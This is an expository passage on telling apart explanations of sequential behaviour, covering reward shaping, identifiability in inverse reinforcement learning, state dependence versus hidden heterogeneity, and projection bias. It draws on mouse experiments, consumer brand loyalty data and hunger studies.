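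The terms in $v$ are an example of reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding $\gamma\Upsilon(s') - \Upsilon(s)$ to the reward for each step leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Here $\Upsilon$, called a potential, is any function of the state. The additions cancel along the way:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Upsilon(s_{t+1}) - \Upsilon(s_t)\big) = -\Upsilon(s_0)$$

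Every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

This ambiguity becomes worse when the reward may depend on history, because the potential may depend on history too. Suppose a mouse wants only water and places no value on being home. Let the potential be 1 if the mouse has been home since its last drink and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The shaped reward then adds 0.9 when the mouse reaches home after a drink, subtracts 0.1 for each later step on the way to the water, and subtracts 1 for the step that reaches it. The mouse behaves exactly as before, but an observer who recovered the shaped reward could report that the mouse values going home after drinking.

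A richer state also leaves more free values. A switching model has a separate function $v$ for each mode, so three modes over the 127 nodes of the mouse labyrinth leave 381 free values if the reward can depend on any node and action. A reward over whole histories has a free value for every history. The two translations increase the number of possible accounts, and shaping produces a family of rewards for each one.

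Restrictions on the reward can remove much of this freedom. Cao and colleagues show that most policies fit no reward that depends only on the current cell, and they give conditions under which such a reward, if one exists, is unique up to an added constant. In the corridor, whether it is unique depends on what happens at the walls. If a mouse that pushes against a wall stays where it is, its policy determines the reward for every cell up to a constant. If the walls instead force it to turn around, it alternates between odd and even cells. An observer can then compare the rewards at home and water, which are both odd cells, but can't compare the rewards of odd cells with those of even ones. Raising the reward for every even cell by the same amount would not change any choice, because both actions always lead to the same kind of cell.

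Data from a second setting can also help. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent keeps the same reward under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities or discount factors, at most one reward fits both policies, again up to a constant. If none fits, something else in the model is wrong, such as the state or the planning rule. This doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, where the planner is also unknown. In that case, observing the agent in more environments need not reveal the reward.

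*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that two methods may produce the same policy but support different interpretations of the reward. With the corridor mouse's shaped reward for going home, for example, the policy would be right even though the interpretation of the reward would be wrong.

### When more data changes nothing

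Some models make different predictions in principle but agree about everything the data could contain. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Kabir Murjani and Nisarg Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner's records therefore never include a shipment sent on the lane just after a late one, so the planner can't learn from them whether lateness persists, however many years they cover.

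Suppose an observer gives two models the prior weights $w$ and $w'$. After a record $h$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{w\,L(h)}{w'\,L'(h)}$$

where $L$ and $L'$ are the probabilities that the models assign to the observations, given the actions. If these are equal for every record that the current policy can produce, they cancel, and the odds stay at $w/w'$ forever. An observer watching the odds fail to move could easily mistake this for slow learning.

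Visiting every relevant situation doesn't guarantee that an agent can tell two models apart either. Murjani and Patel prove this with a small T-maze, in which an agent sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run. In one model, the maze's state stores the cue, and running reveals the same side again. In the other, the maze has no memory, and running reveals a random side. Waiting produces either side with equal probability in both models. An agent that always waits therefore passes through every state of the first model, but its record never favors either model. Running once could rule out the first model, because seeing left and then right after running is impossible in that model and has a probability of one quarter in the second.

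Murjani and Patel also provide a procedure that finds such gaps. It runs the two models side by side and checks, at every pair of states the policy can reach, whether they predict different observations after any action the policy might take. If they never do, the models are equivalent for records of any length. Otherwise, the procedure returns the nearest pair where they differ and the action that exposes the difference. If the agent's usual policy can't separate the models, the observer can repeat the search with a wider set of actions to find an experiment that does. In the T-maze, that experiment is to run after seeing the cue. Murjani and Patel tested the procedure on 3,700 pairs of models, and it agreed with a brute-force comparison of possible records on all of them.

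More varied behavior helps distinguish the two models only if it includes a sequence for which their predictions differ. In one simulated task, a payoff becomes available only after the agent pulls a first lever and then a second. If the agent never pulls the second lever, or pulls it every time, its behavior doesn't distinguish the models.

These results are for comparing models of environments, but an observer of the corridor mouse already knows the corridor and wants to compare models of the mouse. If both models are reward machines or other finite memories with fixed rules, the observer can swap inputs and outputs, treating the places the mouse reaches as inputs and its actions as outputs. The search must also track the mouse's current cell, because the corridor limits where the mouse can go next. Murjani and Patel describe an extension of this kind, which makes the search larger.

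The observer would have to estimate the mouse's action probabilities from counts, so chance differences would be a problem, as they are when inferring a reward machine. Murjani and Patel suggest ignoring differences smaller than a set tolerance. A workable tolerance exists for their method if the largest estimation error is less than a quarter of the smallest real difference between the models.

Hidden modes are harder to handle because the procedure requires the record to determine the model's state, but the record determines only the probability of each mode. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, as the left-right example shows. An extension to switching models would have to compare whole sets of mode probabilities, which the procedure doesn't do.

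In the corridor, as in the T-maze, two models that fit can predict the same behavior. If a mouse never turns back between the two ends, a habit of continuing in the same direction predicts the same moves as a reward machine that tracks the last end visited, even though the mouse passes through every cell and the machine through both nodes. The missing experiment is to make the mouse turn around halfway to the water, for example with a temporary barrier. Once the barrier is gone, a mouse following the habit should continue toward home, while one following the reward machine should turn back toward the water.

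### Three models of the same mice

*Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making* (Beron, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) gives a laboratory example of equivalent models. The researchers trained thirsty mice to choose between two ports whose chances of giving water changed over time. They modeled the choices with logistic regression, with reinforcement learning, and with a form of Bayesian inference that included a tendency to repeat the last choice. They showed that the three models were mathematically equivalent and that all of them described the mice's choices accurately.

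A simple case shows how models with such different names can coincide. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the mouse goes right on trial $t$ and -1 if it goes left. A regression might predict the next choice from all the earlier ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\rho$ for each trial further back. A learning model might instead keep a single number $m$ and update it after every choice:

$$m_{t+1} = \rho\, m_t + \beta x_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_{t+1} = \beta\big(x_t + \rho x_{t-1} + \rho^2 x_{t-2} + \dots\big)$$

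If $m$ starts at zero, the two models make the same predictions. One researcher could call $m$ a habit and another a learned preference. Replacing $x_t$ with a combination of choices and rewards makes the regression more realistic, but the models are still equivalent.

Beron and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the mice were ideal Bayesian observers, because the mice tended to repeat their choices despite new evidence. Even so, the mice collected water at nearly the maximum rate. Their choices therefore support a tendency to repeat, but they don't show whether the mice were updating values or inferring which port was better.

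Brain recordings may help separate models that predict the same choices but different internal processes. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* recorded dopamine in mice performing a similar task. The correct port gave water on 75 percent of attempts, the other port never did, and they swapped after 7 to 23 rewards. A mouse that understood these rules would expect water with a probability of 0.75 after one drop on the new side. A mouse that averaged its recent outcomes would raise its expectation more gradually, so the second drop should surprise it more than it would the first mouse. If dopamine tracks such surprises, its release after the second drop could separate the two models. The study's conclusion, stated in its title, favors inference.

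### Restrictions that can break a tie

To test the accounts against each other, an observer has to limit them before looking at the data. One way is to limit the number of modes. Over 20 left-right choices, an unrestricted policy has 1,048,575 separate probabilities, one for every history that can come before a choice. A model with two modes has only five numbers to fit: the chance of going right in each mode, the chance of leaving each mode, and the starting odds. The model has to predict the choice after every history from these five numbers, so the data can prove it wrong. Limiting the number of nodes makes reward machines testable in the same way. The observer needs a reason for either limit, because adding modes or nodes can usually make a failed model fit.

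An observer can tell a habit from hidden modes by limiting how the habit uses memory. For example, one habit depends on a running average of past choices, with a weight of about 0.75 on each new choice and a strength of about 1.5. It gives the same chance of going right as the two-mode model at the start (0.5), after one right (0.756) and after two (0.805). But after a right and then a left, the habit gives a 0.300 chance of going right, while the two-mode model gives 0.395. With a little over 100 choices made after that sequence, the difference would exceed two standard errors. If the habit could use the past in any way, the observer could adjust its rule to remove the difference.

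Measuring a variable also keeps the observer from adjusting it to fit the behavior. If the observer estimates thirst from the mouse's water intake, the account makes a firm prediction that once the place and the level of thirst are known, earlier moves should no longer help predict the next one. They could still help if there were a hidden mode. Changing thirst deliberately, or using some other outside event, gives a stronger test of what causes the mouse to turn.

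Finally, the observer has to state how the agent plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows why with a person considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of -1, exercising -16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. The person discounts a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. At the start, buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better.

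What the person does depends on the planning rule:

| Planning rule | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Resolute: keep to the original plan | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naive: make a new plan at each step, without expecting to abandon it | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated: expect the later change of mind | Goes home without buying |

All three people have the same reward. An observer who assumed ordinary exponential discounting and saw the naive person buy a membership and go home would have to conclude that buying a membership was enjoyable in itself.

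Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent doesn't discount exponentially, IRL generally can't learn enough about its reward to identify the policy that would be best for it, even if the planning rule is known. With exponential discounting, the logarithmic reward fits a soft-optimal agent at any discount factor below 1, however far ahead the agent plans. Requiring the reward to depend only on the agent's location rules out that explanation whenever the agent prefers one action to another in the same place, because the logarithmic reward differs between the two actions.

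## Testing what causes the change: past choices, hidden drift or habit

After drinking, a mouse in the corridor usually turns for home. Drinking may cause the turn, by quenching the mouse's thirst or moving its reward machine to the next node. Alternatively, a hidden mode may change independently of drinking, in which case the mouse would have turned for home even without a drink. These explanations therefore make different predictions about what the mouse would have done if its recent past had been different.

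Statisticians faced a similar question in accident data in the 1940s. People who have had one accident are more likely to have another. The first accident may have made them more accident-prone, or they may have been so all along.

### Prediction without causation

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, applies the question to unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to lose their jobs again. Unemployment itself may raise the risk, perhaps because people miss out on work experience. Heckman calls this true state dependence, meaning that an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would behave differently later. In what he calls spurious state dependence, some people were always more at risk, and past unemployment is only a sign of a lasting difference that the observer hasn't measured. A short-term jobs program can lower unemployment for years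 if the state dependence is true, but has no lasting effect if it is spurious.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back. A red ball stands for the event, such as unemployment.

| What happens to the urns | Do past draws predict later ones? | Do they cause them? |
|---|---|---|
| All urns are the same and never change | No | No |
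| Urns differ between people but never change | Yes | No |
| Drawing red adds more red balls | Yes | Yes |
| Random balls replace some of the contents after each draw | Yes, but less as time passes | No |

Thirst, habit and history-dependent reward are like the urn that gains red balls, because a past action affects the next one. A mode that drifts on its own is like the urn with random replacements.

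Records of draws can't always separate these cases. Suppose everyone starts with one red and one black ball, and each draw adds a ball of the color drawn. Someone who draws red first then has a 2/3 chance of drawing red again. Now suppose that the urns never change, but the share of red balls varies evenly across people from 0 to 1. People who draw red first tend to have more red balls, and their chance of drawing red again is also 2/3. In both cases, any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has the probability

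$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

An observer cannot tell the two explanations apart, however many people they follow. In Heckman's version, only red draws add balls, so the order of draws can distinguish the explanations. Red then black has a probability of 1/6, while black then red has a probability of 1/4. With fixed urns, both orders would be equally likely.

An experimenter could tell even the equivalent pair apart by forcing everyone to draw red first. The chance of red on the next draw would then be 2/3 with the changing urns but only 1/2 with the fixed ones, because a forced draw gives no evidence about a person's urn.

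Heckman found evidence of both kinds of persistence in data on married women's employment. Among women beyond their childbearing years, past work made current work more likely, even after flexible controls for hidden differences. Weaker controls greatly exaggerated this effect. The hidden differences faded over time, so they looked more like drift than permanent traits.

### Using an outside influence on the earlier choice

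Economists can rarely control people's choices, but prices and other outside events influence them. Gary Chamberlain based a test on this in *Panel Data*, a 1984 handbook chapter. If last week's price can affect this week's purchase only through last week's purchase, it should help predict this week's purchase only if past purchases affect present ones.

A linear example shows why. Let $y_t$ be the amount someone buys in week $t$ and $x_t$ the size of the discount. With state dependence of strength $\rho$,

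$$y_t = \beta x_t + \rho y_{t-1} + e_t = \beta x_t + \rho\beta x_{t-1} + \rho^2\beta x_{t-2} + \dots$$

where the final dots include the random influences $e$. With a drifting taste $u_t$ instead,

$$y_t = \beta x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \rho u_{t-1} + e_t$$

If $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, a discount of one unit last week adds 0.6 to this week's purchases under state dependence and nothing under drift. Last week's purchases predict this week's in both cases, so the observer needs the past discount to distinguish state dependence from drift.

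The test depends on several assumptions:

- The outside influence must shift the earlier choice.
- It must vary for reasons unrelated to the person's hidden tastes.
- It must have no other route to the present choice.

In *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand*, Keane (2013) considers the second assumption plausible for groceries, since one person's tastes hardly affect a supermarket's prices. The third is more doubtful, because shoppers may judge today's price against the prices they remember, use past prices to predict the next sale, or take a history of high prices as a sign of quality. In each case, past prices would matter even if past purchases of the brand did not. The test can also miss real state dependence. If shoppers pay more for brands they know, familiar brands may charge higher prices, which obscures the effect of past discounts.

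Chamberlain also proves that every test of this kind must assume something about the form of people's tastes. Suppose each shopper sees either a high or a low price in each of ten weeks. An observer could posit 1,024 types of shopper, one for each possible price sequence. A shopper's type would then determine all past prices, so past prices would add no information once the type was known.

Random assignment solves this problem. If an experimenter sets prices by flipping coins, the sequence of prices doesn't depend on a shopper's earlier tastes. Any lasting effect of a past price must then come from the price itself or from what the shopper did in response. The experimenter still has to rule out direct effects of the price, but doesn't need a theory of how tastes vary.

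### Why shoppers keep buying the same brand

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, applied several such tests to supermarket purchases from 1993 to 1995. They studied 355 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 429 that bought margarine. In their model, the utility of brand $j$ on trip $t$ is

$$u_{jt} = \alpha_j + \eta\, p_{jt} + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[s_t = j] + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

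Here $\alpha_j$ is the household's taste for brand $j$, $p_{jt}$ is the brand's price, $\eta$ is the household's response to price and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is a random influence. The variable $s_t$ is the brand the household bought last, so $\gamma$ measures loyalty to that brand. If the household buys none of the listed brands on a trip, $s_t$ stays the same.

A household that always buys one brand reveals little about $\gamma$, because a strong taste explains its purchases just as well. Discounts help by getting households to try other brands. When households bought a product other than their favorite, it was on discount nearly 60 percent of the time. The useful evidence is what they bought once the price went back up. For example, Minute Maid accounted for 43 percent of orange juice purchases, but households that had last bought it on discount chose it again 74 percent of the time. This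 suggests loyalty but doesn't prove it, since people who already like Minute Maid are also more likely to buy it on discount.

Dubé and colleagues therefore had to model differences in taste carefully. If half the households love a brand and half dislike it, a model that assumes tastes cluster around one average will understate the difference and count some repeat purchases caused by taste as loyalty. To avoid this, Dubé and colleagues described tastes with a mixture of five bell curves. Using ten didn't improve the fit.

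They compared models by log marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, averaged over its plausible parameter values. Scores closer to zero are better, and a difference of 10 points means the data are about 22,000 times more probable under the better model.

| Model | Margarine | Orange juice |
|---|---|---|
| No loyalty | -5,575 | -4,528 |
| Loyalty to the last brand | -5,551 | -4,434 |
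| Loyalty, with trips in random order | -5,581 | -4,503 |
| Past prices, no loyalty | -5,517 | -4,389 |
| Loyalty that can differ after a discount | -5,537 | -4,419 |

Adding the loyalty term improved the score by 94 points for orange juice and 24 for margarine. (The working paper gives the margarine score with loyalty as both -5,551 and -5,501. The 24-point gain uses -5,551, which appears more often and fits the paper's other comparisons better.) Shuffling each household's trips removed the whole gain for margarine, as we would expect if the order of purchases matters and the loyalty term isn't just making up for poorly modeled tastes. For orange juice, 25 of the 94 points remained. Dubé and colleagues treat this score as roughly equal to the one without loyalty, but the term may also absorb some leftover differences in taste.

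Random order would also destroy the traces of a drifting taste, so Dubé and colleagues used two further checks against drift. The first, Chamberlain's, added the prices from the last purchase to a model without loyalty, which improved both scores considerably. They call this only suggestive, because past prices may also shape what shoppers expect to pay. For orange juice, past prices predicted better than the brand last bought, which is another reason for caution. If past prices mattered only through that brand, the brand should predict at least as well as they do.

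The second check, which gives the better evidence against drift, used purchases that began with a discount. If tastes drift, a household that tries a brand because it is cheap has no special liking for it and should lose interest when the price rises. If buying creates loyalty, the household should become loyal whatever its reason for buying. Loyalty after a discount was about as strong as after other purchases in the case of orange juice, and only slightly weaker in the case of margarine.

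Loyalty could still come from the effort of looking for alternatives or from learning about quality. Dubé and colleagues tested the role of search effort with in-store displays, which make other brands easier to find. Displays on rival brands of orange juice made those brands more popular but hardly weakened loyalty to the brand last bought. They tested learning by checking whether loyalty faded as households gained experience with a brand, and it did not. This test is less informative for familiar products, because most households had probably learned about the brands before the records began. The published version, *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (2010), also favors loyalty over search and learning as the explanation.

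The effect is large for many households. For the median household, staying with the last brand was worth $0.44 for margarine, or 28 percent of the average price, and $0.56 for orange juice, or 21 percent. At the 75th percentile, it was worth $1.16 for margarine and $1.15 for orange juice.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Households bought brands before the records began, and the observer doesn't know which brand each household had last bought. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, show that two common shortcuts bias estimates of loyalty in opposite directions. One is to assume that a household starts with no loyalty, which attributes its first purchase entirely to taste and makes loyalty look too weak. The other is to use the first purchase to set $s_t$ but ignore that taste influenced it,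 which makes loyalty look too strong.

They corrected this by treating the starting brand as unknown and calculating how likely each brand was, given the household's tastes. This assumes that buying patterns had settled down before the records began. They then reanalyzed the same 429 margarine households:

| Treatment of the starting brand | Average $\gamma$ | Effect on the odds of buying the last brand |
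|---|---|---|
| No loyalty at the start | 0.67 | Multiplied by 1.9 |
| First purchase unrelated to taste | 3.10 | Multiplied by 22 |
| Corrected | 1.14 | Multiplied by 3.1 |

Simonov and colleagues estimate that the bias is a factor of 2 to 2.5. In these data, the first shortcut gives an estimate about 1.7 times too low, and the second gives one about 2.7 times too high. Both shortcuts gave estimates close to zero in their simulations without loyalty, so the evidence that loyalty exists still holds after the correction.

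Even a correct estimate of $\gamma$ doesn't show whether loyalty is part of the reward, because the loyalty term works exactly like the habit model's repetition term $\kappa$ in the formula for choice. Households may enjoy a familiar brand more, or they may buy it out of habit without wanting it more than the others.

### Making the outcome unwanted

Outcome devaluation separates habits from actions that depend on a current goal. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes the usual steps:

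1. Train an animal to perform an action for a reward.
2. Make the reward unwanted without involving the action, for instance by pairing the food with a toxin.
3. Let the animal perform the action again, but don't deliver the reward.

Experimenters withhold the reward in the last step because otherwise the animal could press the lever, get food that now disgusts it, and learn from that to stop pressing. Without the food, it has to connect the lever with the food's new value by itself. An animal that keeps pressing is probably acting out of habit.

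Adams published the classic experiment in 1982. Rats earned either 100 or 500 sugar pellets by pressing a lever, and some then learned to associate the pellets with illness. These rats pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets if they had earned 100, but about as much if they had earned 500. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) treats it as established that extensive training makes behavior insensitive to devaluation. Its simulated version changes the reward for the food from 1 to -1 after training.

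The pattern has been less reliable since. The 2019 review notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. The evidence in humans is weaker still. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits in people through longer training, including attempts to repeat the one earlier study that had succeeded with healthy people. In that study, images on a screen signaled that pressing a left or right key would earn M&Ms or Fritos. One group trained for one day and another for three, and both then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the repeat attempts, the extra training did not make people less sensitive to the snack's drop in value.

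*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found that repetition did not increase habitual responding, although it made the actions feel more automatic to participants. The study suggests that human habits may take weeks or months of practice to form. These results make it risky to assume that an action has become a habit just because someone has repeated it many times, though they don't show that people lack habits.

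Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn of the opposite mistake, in which a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Suppose that the log-odds of pressing a key equal the value of the snack plus the strength of the habit. A person with a snack value of 3 and no habit presses 95 percent of the time. If devaluation lowers the value only to 2, the person still presses 88 percent of the time. Someone with a snack value of 1 and a habit strength of 2 would also go from 95 to 88 percent, but after a complete devaluation to 0. The experimenter therefore needs to check separately that the reward has lost its value, such as by offering it freely and seeing whether the person eats it.

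### How a wrong model invents modes

These experiments test causes directly. A researcher who only fits a switching model to recorded data may find modes that don't exist, because rare switches and slow changes look similar in the data.

Diebold and Inoue examined this resemblance in *Long Memory and Regime Switching* (2001). A series has long memory if the influence of past values fades so slowly that distant values still matter. One sign of long memory is that the variance of the sum of $T$ observations grows as $T^{2d+1}$, where a larger $d$ means stronger memory. For independent observations, the variance grows in proportion to $T$.

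In their simplest case, a series has random noise around a level that shifts with a small probability $p$ at each step. If the shifts have variance $\sigma^2$, they add approximately

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2\,T^3}{3}$$

to the variance of the sum. Suppose the level shifts only a few times in the whole record, however long the record is. Then $p$ is proportional to $1/T$ and the variance grows as $T^2$, just as it would with long memory and $d = 1/2$. Diebold and Inoue prove that rare switching can pass for long memory in this way, even in very long records.

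The confusion can also run in the other direction. Suppose a mouse has one fixed reward and gradually becomes less thirsty during a session, so that its chance of choosing the water side falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1. An observer who doesn't measure thirst divides each session into equal stages and fits a constant probability to each one, as if the mouse had a different mode in each stage. With enough data, the average log-likelihood per choice in new sessions would be:

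| Model | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| One stage | -0.693 |
| Two stages | -0.611 |
| Three stages | -0.593 |
| Four stages | -0.587 |
| Steady decline | -0.578 |

The mouse has no modes and its reward never changes, but every added stage improves the prediction, with smaller gains after the second. The observer might therefore reasonably settle on two or three modes and name them "thirsty," "undecided" and "sated."

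Held-out data protect against overfitting, but the true model has to be among the candidates before it can win. If $p$ gives the true action probabilities and $q$ gives the model's, the expected held-out score is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log q] = -H(p) - D(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $H(p)$ is how unpredictable the behavior is, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is how much the model's errors lower its score. The observer doesn't know $H(p)$, so a score of -0.593 could belong to a perfect model of an erratic mouse or an imperfect model of a more predictable one. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels $H(p)$ and shows which model has the smaller $D$, but not how large that $D$ is. The labyrinth comparisons have this limit, since none of them included a single reward that depended on the time since the last drink.

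### Three experiments on the corridor mouse

An experimenter can find out what makes the corridor mouse turn by changing one possible cause at a time. Suppose the port has the labyrinth's 90-second delay between drops. The experimenter picks trips at random for the first two experiments, so the mouse's hidden condition can't affect which trips are picked.

1. Give water by hand. As the mouse passes through the middle cell on its way to the port, offer it water from a dropper, one drop on some trips and a full drink on others. On comparison trips, offer an empty dropper. Record which way it goes next.
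2. Block a visit. Repeat the temporary-barrier test for habit, this time at the port, with the barrier up for 10 seconds on some trips and 60 on others. Once the mouse has started back toward home, remove the barrier so that the mouse can notice, and see whether it returns.
3. Change the delay. Cut the refill time to 5 seconds for several sessions, so that the mouse can learn the new timing. Record how long it stays and how many drops it takes.

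The accounts make different predictions in their simplest forms:

| Account | Water by hand | Blocked visit | Shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mode changes on its own | Continues to the port | Returns, but less often after a long block | Leaves after the same time as before |
| Fixed reward that depends on thirst | Turns home more often after a full drink | Returns, at least as often after a long block | Stays until it has had enough |
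| Habit of keeping direction | Continues to the port | Continues home | Leaves as before |
| Reward for one port visit per round trip | Continues to the port | Returns | Leaves after one drop |

If the history-dependent reward counts drinks rather than visits, a single drop should make the mouse turn home as reliably as a full drink. If thirst causes the change, the full drink should have a bigger effect. Testing both amounts therefore distinguishes these explanations when testing only one might not.

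The barrier also allows a version of Chamberlain's test over several trips, because it serves the same purpose as a past price. If visits to the port affect later choices, blocking a visit should change what the mouse does next. The barrier could also change later choices by frightening the mouse, so to check for this the experimenter should sometimes put it up behind the mouse, where it blocks nothing.

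The smaller the difference, the more trips the experimenter would need to detect it. If the mouse continued to the port on 95 percent of comparison trips and 85 percent of trips with water given by hand, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 70 trips of each kind.

A switching model can make the same predictions as a thirst model if drinking makes a change of mode more likely and larger drinks have a larger effect. Both models would then predict that drinking causes the mouse to turn home, but they could still differ in whether the mouse prepares for being thirsty again.

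## Whether the agent plans for its own change

A sated mouse whose single reward depends on thirst will be worse off if its thirst returns when it is far from water, so it has a reason to prepare. A mouse that plans only for its current mode has no reason to prepare for thirst while it is sated.

### Two value equations

In a switching-reward model, the long-run value of an action in mode $z$ includes only that mode's rewards:

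$$Q_z(s,a) = r_z(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_z(s')$$

An agent with one reward over an augmented state, made up of its place and its mode, also averages over the modes it may be in next:

$$Q\big((s,z),a\big) = r_z(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,s)\, V(s',z')$$

The two equations have the same immediate rewards and differ only in the term for future value. A mode-bound planner follows the first equation, and an augmented-state planner follows the second. Unlike the first, the second equation adds rewards from different modes, so it needs a common scale for them.

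All the main switching models with discrete modes use the first equation, and none includes the value of being in another mode. They differ in how they calculate $V_z$. Ke and colleagues use the soft maximum from the standard model, Sheng and colleagues use the value of the best next action in PRISM, and Nguyen and colleagues average the values of the next actions, weighted by the probability of taking each one.

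Nguyen and colleagues argue that drivers can't foresee what will trigger a switch. This argument is weaker for one of their simulations, in which an agent on a grid changes its reward only in two cells. In those cells it switches with probability 0.7 from one reward and 0.5 from the other. An agent that crossed them often enough could learn these probabilities and take them into account, but the simulated agent never does.

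Most behavior doesn't reveal which equation an agent follows. The corridor mouse in its water mode heads for the port under either equation. To tell the planners apart, an observer needs to see an action that has a drawback now and a benefit only in another mode. The mice in the labyrinth had few such actions because they could not carry water away.

### A bottle of water

Suppose a person who isn't thirsty is about to go for a walk. Carrying a bottle of water has a reward of −1. The person will be thirsty later with probability 0.8. Drinking the water will then have a reward of 5 if they are thirsty and 0 otherwise.

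The mode-bound planner values the whole walk as a sated person would, so it assigns the bottle a penalty of 1 and no benefit, and leaves it at home. The augmented-state planner expects a gain of $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ from the bottle, which is more than the penalty, so it carries the bottle.

Real people may fall between these extremes. In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argued that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. They call this projection bias. Let $u(c,z)$ be the utility of consuming $c$ in condition $z$, such as thirsty or sated. Someone now in condition $z$ predicts that the utility in condition $z'$ will be

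$$\tilde u(c, z' \mid z) = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,z') + \alpha\,u(c,z)$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the prediction is correct, and the person is an augmented-state planner. At $\alpha = 1$ the person judges the future entirely by present tastes, as a mode-bound planner does. In between, the expected gain from the bottle is $4(1-\alpha)$, so a person who always picks the better option carries it only if $\alpha$ is below 0.75. A soft-optimal person becomes gradually less likely to carry it:

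| $\alpha$ | Expected gain from the water | Chance of carrying it at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 27% |

The two ways of planning are therefore the ends of one scale, and an observer can try to measure where a person falls on it. The observer needs to know both how often the person carries the bottle and what they choose when actually thirsty, because someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ who values a drink at 5 when thirsty will carry the bottle as often as an unbiased person who values a drink at 2.5.

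A person who foresees being thirsty but underestimates how good water will taste will make much the same choices as one who underestimates how thirsty they will be. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge this and use the first description for convenience. The bias they measure could therefore be partly a mistaken belief about one's future condition.

### Choosing a snack for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured the effects of present and future hunger in the same experiment. They offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of the same two times. The options were fruit or less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars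 and crisps. With 50 people in each group, these percentages chose an unhealthy snack:

| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be sated when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Sated when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Mode-bound planners would ignore their future hunger, making the two numbers in each row equal, while augmented-state planners would ignore their present hunger, making the two numbers in each column equal. People were influenced by both their present and their future hunger.

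Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices of people whose hunger would be the same at both times as their true preferences. This makes it possible to estimate $\alpha$. Under the soft-optimal rule, the log-odds of a choice are proportional to the difference in utility, so projection bias should mix the log-odds in the same way as the utilities. The log-odds are 1.27 for 78 percent, 0.24 for 56 percent and -1.05 for 26 percent. For sated people choosing for a hungry future,

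$$\alpha = \frac{1.27 - 0.24}{1.27 - (-1.05)} \approx 0.44$$

For hungry people choosing for a sated future, the same calculation gives 0.31. Both estimates are well below 1. Each has a standard error of about 0.16, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In two of the groups, the counts that Read and van Leeuwen give differ from these percentages by one person, which hardly changes the estimates. The calculation assumes that everyone in a group has the same tastes. It also assumes that hunger explains the difference between the two times of day, though people may prefer chocolate in the afternoon whether or not they are hungry.

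When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. The share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to 70 percent among people who were sated both times, and from 78 to 92 percent among those who were hungry both times. Projection bias can't explain these changes, because hunger was about the same at both choices.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute such reversals to the extra weight that people give to the present. In their example, a healthy option is worth 25 in the first period and 200 in the next, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 in each. If both start now, a person who halves the value of everything that isn't immediate values the healthy option at 125 and the unhealthy one at 150, and so chooses the unhealthy one. If both start later, the values are 112.5 and 100, so the person chooses the healthy one. This reversal can happen without a change of mode or a failure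 to predict one's tastes.

### Buying for the weather

If projection bias affects purchases, people should overvalue warm clothes on cold days. Suppose a coat costs \$130 and will be useful on 60 days, at an average value of \$2 a day. It is worth \$120 in total, so the buyer should not buy it. On a cold day, when wearing the coat would be worth \$3, someone with $\alpha = 0.4$ predicts an average of \$2.40 a day, or \$144 in total, and orders it. If the coat arrives in milder weather, the buyer may well send it back.

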